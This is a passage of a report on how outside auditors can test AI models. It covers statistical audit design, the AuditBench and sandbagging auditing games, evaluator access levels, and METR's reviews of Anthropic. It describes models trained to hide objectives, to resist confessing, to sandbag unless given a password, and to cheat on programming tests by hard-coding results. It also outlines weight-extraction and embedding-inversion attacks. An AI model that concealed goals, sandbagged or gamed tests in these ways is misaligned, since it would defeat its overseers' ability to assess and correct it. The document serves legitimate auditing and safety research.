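Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test to decide how much evidence is enough. In an invented example, a developer claims that its model gets at most 5% of answers wrong. The auditor presumes this is true, asks 200 questions and finds 17 wrong answers. If the error rate were 5%, we would expect 10 wrong answers, and 17 or more would occur only 2.4% of the time. An auditor who accepts a 5% risk of rejecting a true claim would reject this one. The law could instead put the burden of proof on the developer. The auditor would then presume that the error rate was above 5% until the developer had strong evidence that it was not.

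Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, calculate how many checks an auditor needs if the model's owner does most of the work but may lie about the results. They use "black-box" and "gray-box" to describe access to the test data rather than to the model, and neither kind of access requires the model's activations. With black-box sampling, the auditor collects fresh inputs, such as real conversations, without controlling how they arise. With gray-box sampling, the auditor and the owner share a program that generates inputs, and they can choose its random seed.

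Let g be the gap between the largest error in a claim that the auditor is willing to accept and the smallest error that the auditor wants to catch. A simple version of the procedure has three steps:

1. The auditor specifies about 1/g² test inputs.
2. The owner runs the model on all of them and reports whether it passed or failed each one.
3. The auditor checks that the average matches the claim, then repeats about 1/g of the tests, chosen at random.

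If false reports shift the average by g, at least a share g of the reports must be false. The chance that k random checks miss all of them is therefore at most

(1 − g)^k.

For g = 0.01, 300 checks would miss the deception less than 5% of the time. The table gives the number of inputs and tests the auditor needs, leaving out constant factors.

| Arrangement | Inputs the auditor draws | Tests the auditor runs |
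|---|---|---|
| No help from the owner | 1/g² | 1/g² |
| Help from the owner, black-box sampling | 1/g² | 1/g |
| Help from the owner, gray-box sampling | 1/g | 1/g |

With g = 0.01, 1/g² is 10,000 and 1/g is 100. The owner's help reduces the number of tests with either kind of sampling, but only gray-box sampling also reduces the number of inputs the auditor has to draw. Couteau and colleagues prove that black-box sampling needs the larger number of inputs unless the measured rate is close to 0 or 1.

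The saving has a drawback, because auditors rarely care how a model performs on generated data for its own sake. The auditor and the owner also have to grade answers in nearly the same way, disagreeing by less than half of g on average. The procedure checks an average that the auditor has already chosen to measure, so it can't discover a flaw that nobody thought of.

### Small models give up their flaws to queries

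For models with few inputs, queries can also reveal unknown flaws. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict the outcome of a stroke from 25 facts about the patient. They made 24 copies and planted one flaw in each. Some underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others had an implausible jump in risk at a certain age, blood pressure or time since the stroke.

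GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times through a tool that returned only predictions, without being told that some models had planted flaws. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. A conventional program, written with knowledge of the three kinds of flaw, found all 24 flaws.

Liu and Yang also gave the auditor the weights of two unaltered neural networks. With the weights, the auditor's descriptions of these networks accounted for 95.1% of the variation in their predictions, compared with 94.7% when it could only send queries. Access to the weights added almost nothing because the auditor could already vary any of the 25 inputs and measure the exact effect.

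However, the auditor also reported many other problems. Of 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed. Most of the failed reports described something real but too small to count, but 15% of all 1,089 described something that wasn't in the model. Anyone who uses such an auditor therefore has to test its reports against the model.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

A language model accepts any text, so an auditor can't vary its inputs one by one. In 2025 Marks and colleagues tested whether people could find a hidden flaw in such a model. They trained the model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and not to reveal this objective. Teams who knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model with behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data.

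*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without those samples failed.

Four teams are too few to measure the value of any tool. If one team was going to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without the training data. The result is good evidence that people can find a hidden objective, and weaker evidence that the training data made the difference. It doesn't show how much the interpretability tools contributed. The audit of Claude Haiku 3.5 with Natural Language Autoencoders also suggests that the right training data can make it unnecessary to read the activations. A provider could share such data without exposing any activations.

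Human teams can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so later studies mostly use AI agents as auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel. The agent found seven of the ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models.

### AuditBench: better questions beat a look inside

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Of the four models with each behaviour, two learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it. One model in each pair had stronger training against confessing.

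The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The table shows some of the success rates across all the models.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Other prompt formats, with prompts written by the auditor | 34.5% to 35.0% |
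| The same formats, with varied prompts written by a second model | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Results of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Activations shifted towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. They used the same prompt formats as the unsuccessful tools, but a second model wrote a varied set of prompts and the auditor received all the answers. The auditor used the formats poorly by itself, and in two thirds of the audits that offered one of them, the auditor never tried it.

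Five tools used the model's internals. Three only read activations: the logit lens, a sparse autoencoder and an Activation Oracle. The other two steered the model, which means adding numbers to its activations to shift its behaviour. On models that had learned from documents and received weaker training against confession, these five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, they lowered it by about 3.5 points. On the hardest models, no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

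Internals did make a large difference in some cases. One model was sceptical about AI regulation, but only when a user brought up specific legislation. With chat alone, the auditor identified this in one of 16 attempts. The sparse autoencoder pointed it towards regulation, and it succeeded in eight. It succeeded in 14 with the Activation Oracle, but in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

A tool can also give a good clue that the auditor fails to use. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results, and the autoencoder found features related to competitive programming. The auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. A stronger auditor might have followed the clue, so the figures partly reflect the limits of the auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5.

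*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* found the same ranking. Black-box methods did best in all three of its settings, and reading activations also helped, but less.

### When the model's own explanations can't be trusted

Questioning may do well in these tests because the models' answers reveal what they are hiding. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by training 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. For instance, a model might decide whether to buy a car based on one to four of ten listed facts. A third learned to explain their rule honestly, a third learned to give a false explanation, and a third learned no explanation.

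An automated auditor saw ten decisions by each model and tried to predict that model's other decisions. The table shows the percentage it got right, depending on what else it received.

| Information added to the ten decisions | Honest explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Logit lens | 72.8 | 74.6 | 75.5 |
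| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Gradients | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching, a refined gradient method | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |

When the models explained themselves honestly, asking them worked best. When they didn't, the gradient methods improved the predictions by about 3 to 5 points, while the other methods of reading the internals gave no reliable benefit. A simple program given only the same ten decisions and the fact that the rule was a decision tree scored 76.3%, 77.1% and 78.5%, close to the gradient methods, though an auditor of a real model wouldn't know the form of the rule.

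Zhong and colleagues also derive a limit on what any internal reading can add. If I is the information it gives about the model's decision beyond the earlier decisions, the explanation and the new case, then

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2).

If I = 0.02 nats, the gain is at most 10 percentage points. If the auditor could already work out everything in the reading, both I and the gain are zero.

The logit lens seems to have had this problem. Its scores depended mostly on which fact they referred to, such as the car's colour. Whether the rule used that fact explained only about 2% more of the variation, compared with 56% for relevance patching. The lens showed that the model was representing the colour, but not whether colour affected the decision. Gradients helped because they measure that effect, but an auditor who receives only activations can't calculate them.

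How researchers train such models can also affect the results. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the Pando models they examined had become worse at ordinary conversation, and retrained 80 of them with a gentler method. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models that regained the most general ability, so its poor results may partly reflect damage from the original training.

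### Behaviour that nobody planted

Artificial flaws can also make internals look more useful than they are, because training on one narrow behaviour can leave unusually clear traces in the activations. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for strange behaviour that had arisen naturally. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short program that picks a random number, giving the range as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11 in 26 of 30 attempts. The program's parameter names had misled the model, which made this mistake only once in 30 attempts after the researchers changed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

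The researchers collected many such cases and asked another AI model to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. The predictor could read the original conversation, and in some conditions it could also use Activation Oracles, Natural Language Autoencoders or sparse autoencoders. None of these tools improved its predictions, and the result was the same with predictors from three companies.

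The tools usually detected both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely linked them. Among the edits that changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6%. An auditor normally doesn't need to predict the effect of an edit, since anyone with black-box access can make the edit and see what happens. The experiment doesn't rule out that activations could help auditors choose which edits to try.

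### What changes when auditors can train the model

Auditors with white-box access can also fine-tune a model and see how it responds. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) compared fine-tuning with questioning and probes. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test, which could make a dangerous model look safe. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three performed normally but had harmless odd habits. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

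In the first phase, the auditors spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and applying probes for deception. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagging all three harmless models. Tossing a coin for each model would have given 2.5 correct answers on average.

The probes were still the most useful tool in that phase. They correctly signalled deception in one sandbagger on many tests, and Taylor and colleagues rate them well above the black-box methods. But they also raised false alarms over harmless habits such as double negatives, and the auditors struggled to tell when to trust them.

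In the second phase, the auditors could train the models on a few correct answers. A single worked example restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. The auditors found the sandbagger they had missed, but their total rose only to two out of five, because training sometimes improved the harmless models too. A higher score after training therefore doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. This matters less when the aim is to learn how capable a model is, since the score after training is the one that counts. Taylor and colleagues recommend training for this purpose for now. They caution that models that sandbag to pursue their own goals may be harder to restore than models with a password.

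*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports another success from changing the model. Its method worked on all seven of the AuditBench models in its main test. The paper had screened 13 models and kept only the seven that showed their supposed behaviour in more than half of their answers to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than an unaltered model did. If a planted behaviour is weak, an audit may fail for that reason rather than because the auditor's tools are inadequate.

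Changing a model doesn't always help the auditor. In AuditBench, models steered towards honesty often claimed to have faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time investigating those claims.

### Combining unreliable methods

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher and co-author of *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. The argument was that a deceptive model could easily produce reassuring text, but that faking its internal processing would be much harder. Nanda now thinks this argument holds behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability. A model may behave well because it recognises a test, but interpretability tools also make errors, and a search that finds no sign of deception may have missed it.

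Nanda expects neither approach to be highly reliable for systems far more intelligent than people, though he is unsure what large numbers of AI researchers might discover. He recommends using several imperfect methods together, with interpretability as a separate source of evidence and a way to improve behavioural tests.

How much a second method adds depends on whether it misses the same flaws as the first. Suppose questioning finds 60% of flaws and a probe finds 40%. If their misses are independent, together they find

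1 − (0.4 × 0.6) = 76%.

If the probe finds only flaws that questioning has already found, the total stays at 60%. False alarms add up in the same way. If questioning wrongly flags 5% of harmless models and the probe 10%, and these mistakes are independent, an auditor who acts on either alarm will wrongly flag 14.5% of them.

The sandbagging game gives some support for combining methods, because the probes gave a correct signal about one model while the transcripts misled the auditors about others. AuditBench shows that black-box methods can also complement each other. With chat alone, the auditor recognised a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but identified undue deference to users in only 17. With the results of automated test conversations, it recognised the concern for animal welfare in 37 attempts and the deference in 41. But AuditBench added only one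 tool at a time, so it did not measure how many more flaws an auditor would find by combining the best questioning with a reading of the activations.

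## What does exposing representations cost, and who gets to see them?

An outside auditor can read a closed model's activations only if the developer supplies them. Developers rarely do, partly because competitors can use activations to learn how a model works, and partly because an embedding can reveal the private text it came from. Providing access also takes staff time, and reading every layer of a large model takes a lot of computing.

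### Log-probabilities give away a model's width

Some companies don't publish a language model's width, d, which is the length of the list of numbers that its readout turns into token scores. But the scores carry information about d, because the readout can't turn a short list of numbers into a longer list of scores that all vary independently.

As an invented example, take a model with a width of 2 and three tokens, whose scores are

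s₁ = z₁, s₂ = z₂, s₃ = z₁ + z₂.

For every prompt, the third score is the sum of the other two. An observer who noticed this pattern would conclude that only two numbers determine all three scores. Log-probabilities preserve the pattern, apart from a constant added to every score.

Carlini and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that this works on commercial models. They recovered the final matrices of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 each, and found that the models had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its final matrix would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response.

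The final matrix holds a small share of a large model's weights, about 618 million of 175 billion (0.35%) in GPT-3. The attack therefore exposes a trade secret without giving anyone a working copy of the model. Charnock and colleagues cite the attack as a risk of grey-box access, but still judge that companies could give evaluators log-probabilities without significant danger.

Activations reveal more. An observer can read the model's width from the length of the list of activations, without an attack. With exact scores as well, the observer can work out a linear readout completely. Charnock and colleagues warn that gradients and activations could also help outsiders recover other parameters, which is the best commercial argument for controlling how many of these numbers a developer shares.

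### Embeddings can be turned back into text

A list of numbers often reveals the text it encodes, even when its entries have no names. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token passages word for word from their embeddings, and recovered full names from the embeddings of clinical notes. Adding a little random noise made recovery much harder and barely affected the embeddings' usefulness for search, so a provider has some defence.

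Morris and colleagues could query the model that had produced the embeddings. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha and colleagues had no such access, but they translated embeddings from an unknown model into the space of a known one well enough to infer sensitive facts about the documents. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost certainly produce different activations inside a language model, and they reconstructed exact prompts from those activations.

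A company that stores activations should protect them as carefully as the conversations they came from. But privacy is a poor reason to refuse activations to an auditor who sends in test prompts, since the auditor already knows what the prompts say. The risk arises when the activations come from other people's text, such as logs of users' conversations or a library of embedded medical records.

### Neighbours are somebody's records

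A display of neighbours can disclose private data without any attack, because it shows users stored examples. Doctors in the heartbeat study saw 50 training beats for each new one, and people in the skin study saw three training photographs at a time.

The exposure grows with use. Suppose a hospital has N = 10,000 stored records and shows k = 5 of them with each new case. If every record were equally likely to appear, the share that had appeared at least once after q cases would be about

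1 − (1 − k/N)^q.

After 2,000 cases, this comes to 63%. In practice some records would come up repeatedly and others hardly ever, so the share would probably be lower. But someone looking for a particular kind of record could choose inputs that bring it up.

Removing names helps only partly. Someone with a copy of a patient's scan could submit it, and a neighbour at distance zero would suggest that the patient is in the collection. If the collection contains only cancer cases, that reveals a diagnosis.

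A hospital could show neighbours only to staff who may already see the records, or build the library from the records of patients who have agreed to it. A small library is enough for some purposes, as Sun and colleagues found with 1% of the ImageNet training set. The display could also show only the neighbours' labels and distances, but doctors then couldn't compare the traces.

Wrapper boxes make the conflict harder to avoid, because each voting example that the hospital hides for privacy makes the explanation less faithful.

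### Letting auditors analyse a model they can't copy

Developers can protect a model without refusing all access to its internals. One way to provide the "de facto white-box" access that Casper and colleagues describe, in which auditors can run any analysis but can't copy the parameters, works like this:

1. The developer gives the auditor a mock model and mock data, with complete access to both.
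2. The auditor writes and debugs the analysis on them.
3. The developer's servers run the finished analysis on the real model.
4. The auditor receives the results.

An auditor who wants to know whether layer 20 represents the user's politics could submit a probe and get back its accuracy without seeing any activations.

Such a service could leak the model's weights even if they stay on the server. Casper and colleagues point out that a small subset of the weights would reveal little, but the products of weights and activations might let someone reconstruct the model. If an activation is 3 and its product with a weight is 6, the weight must be 2. The developer therefore has to limit what the service returns, and could use security as an excuse to block an awkward test. Casper and colleagues suggest letting the developer object to a particular request and having somebody rule on the objection.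 They consider it an open problem to design a service that is comprehensive, flexible and secure.

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman et al., 2024) describes the National Deep Inference Fabric, a research service at Northeastern University that already provides remote access to activations. Researchers write code that reads or changes activations at chosen points, and the service runs it on a shared copy of the model. It covers open-weight models, such as the version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights. Anyone can download these models, so the service saves researchers the cost of hardware but has no secret weights to protect. It shows that remote analysis is practical for very large models, but it hasn't been tested against users trying to steal a model.

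A *secure enclave* offers stronger protection. This is a sealed part of a processor that can work on data without letting the machine's owner read it, so the developer could keep the weights private and the auditor could keep the test questions private. A zero-knowledge proof could let a developer prove that it ran the agreed model without revealing the model. Charnock and colleagues caution that these tools probably have to become more efficient before they are reliable for large computations. Enclaves also require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

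The low-tech alternative is to bring auditors to the developer's offices, where they can work more flexibly than through an interface, on equipment the developer controls. Casper and colleagues compare this with nuclear safeguards, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.

Contracts would have to cover what auditors remember. Financial auditors already sign confidentiality clauses and work under agreed terms of engagement, and US law restricts their conflicts of interest. Charnock and colleagues worry that evaluators who work for several AI companies could accidentally pass on know-how. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be the greater risk, since competitors regularly try to recruit them. However, a company has more power over its employees than over outside auditors, and it's unclear whether contracts alone would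 restrain auditors as effectively.

### Three levels, with activations only at the top

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, AL1 to AL3, that combine access to a model, information about it and time to study it. Each level includes the model access granted at the level below.

| | AL1, black-box | AL2, grey-box | AL3, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Queries, written reasoning, versions from different points in training, a version without harmlessness training, and safety filters that can be switched off | Adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control over sampling, log-probabilities and the safety filters' responses | Adds full access to activations, gradients, logits and filters, and fine-tuning with a chosen loss function |
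| Training data | Topics covered and excluded | The same | A detailed breakdown, and how the developer selected the data |
| The developer's own tests | Statements about the results | Adds a detailed description of the methods | Adds full reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

The middle level, AL2, would not support most of the methods in this report. Charnock and colleagues generally classify activations as grey-box access, but they don't list them under AL2. An evaluator at AL2 could therefore look for low-probability answers but couldn't find an input's neighbours, train a probe or question an Activation Oracle.

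This may be a smaller loss than it sounds, because AL2 includes fine-tuning, which restored the full performance of both sandbagging models in Taylor and colleagues' auditing game. An evaluator measuring a model's capabilities might reasonably prefer AL2 to read-only access to every activation.

The danger also doesn't rise neatly with the depth of access. A version of the model without harmlessness training could help a malicious evaluator plan a cyberattack, yet access to it counts as AL1. A company that grants this access but refuses to share activations can't justify the refusal by the risk of misuse alone, and needs the commercial argument as well.

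Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and models with low systemic risk, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for step changes or for cases where a release depends on the result. They consider AL2 feasible because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks, and existing safeguards can probably handle any that remain. Companies have also provided parts of it before, such as OpenAI's fine-tuning and log-probabilities. They found no precedent for AL3, since no external evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model as of January 2026.

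### What does the EU Code mean by "appropriate"?

Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators but doesn't list what they should receive. Charnock and colleagues therefore match each of their levels to a phrase in the Code's definition: AL1 to "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" processes.

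The Code's definition sets one standard rather than these three grades. It calls a measure appropriate if it is suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practices, the state of the art or more innovative processes that go beyond it. If a risk required deeper access, a company couldn't defend black-box access merely by showing that it was common. Charnock and colleagues accept part of this, noting that best practice may not be enough for compliance and that the Code is open to interpretation. Their levels are most useful for describing what access an evaluator received.

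The Code is more precise about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, external evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4, and Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. By that measure, these evaluations fell short of even AL1. An evaluator with so little time would struggle to build and test a probe, even with access to activations.

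### What evaluators have actually received

The deepest access evaluators have recently received has mostly been to information about models. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and US government evaluators several versions of their safety filters, along with details of the filters' design and known weaknesses. OpenAI also gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, a statement that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's own. Such a statement is easy to provide, but the evaluator can't check it.

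METR had wider access in its later work. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read unredacted drafts of Anthropic's argument. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it got access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to the models' raw written reasoning. The companies also shared information about how they used and monitored AI internally. The summary of what they provided doesn't list activations, embeddings or gradients.

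Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes had much less to work from in their October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their only source was Anthropic's internal risk report, and they call the review relatively lightweight. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. A review of this kind can find gaps in a company's reasoning but not evidence the company overlooked.

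Two weeks later METR published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), along with its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR based the review on a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. It agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

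Publication has its own terms, and they affect what readers can check.

| METR's work in 2026 | What the company could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Redact its own information, or leave silently before approving any for release, but not veto the report | METR reported no further important redactions except where its text noted them |
| Misalignment review, October | Veto or redact the review | Anthropic redacted nothing |
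| AI R&D assessment, November | Redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

Anthropic said the November redactions protected confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose that redactions had affected the evidence. The public therefore knows what METR concluded and roughly what is missing, but has to trust METR's judgement of the redacted material, so giving evaluators deeper access doesn't necessarily let anyone else examine more.

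METR acknowledges in the Frontier Risk Report that this judgement is under pressure because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to permanent outside evaluators. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without the company's editorial control. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI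 Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, though Anthropic can still require some redactions.

This is on-site access with contractual limits, much as Casper and colleagues proposed. It could go beyond AL3 on information, since the evaluators can follow how the company makes decisions as well as read what it writes down. Whether it reaches AL3 on the model depends on which internal tools the six may use. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

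SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. SE Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The rules for accountants would treat many such ties as conflicts of interest.

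METR has shown that it will disagree with Anthropic, which partly answers the charge of dependence. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 edition of the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion. But METR still has no power to insist on access, so the objection about authority stands. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could do little except tell the public.

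A law could change that. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with embedded evaluators as one of its five principles. The others are risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and control over the pace of development. US companies have so far made only voluntary promises, including a pledge in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent evaluators. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far they involved third-party evaluators, but doesn't require them to admit any.

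The EU's AI Act goes further. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to help, and request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Commission can fine a provider that refuses. This power could plausibly extend to activations, although the article names neither activations nor weights. Only the Commission can request this access, and the article gives no rights to a hospital that uses a model or an auditor the hospital hires. A law based on Amodei's proposal would also need clear wording, because "employee-like access" could mean anything from reading internal documents to changing the model's activations, depending on which employee the legislators meant.
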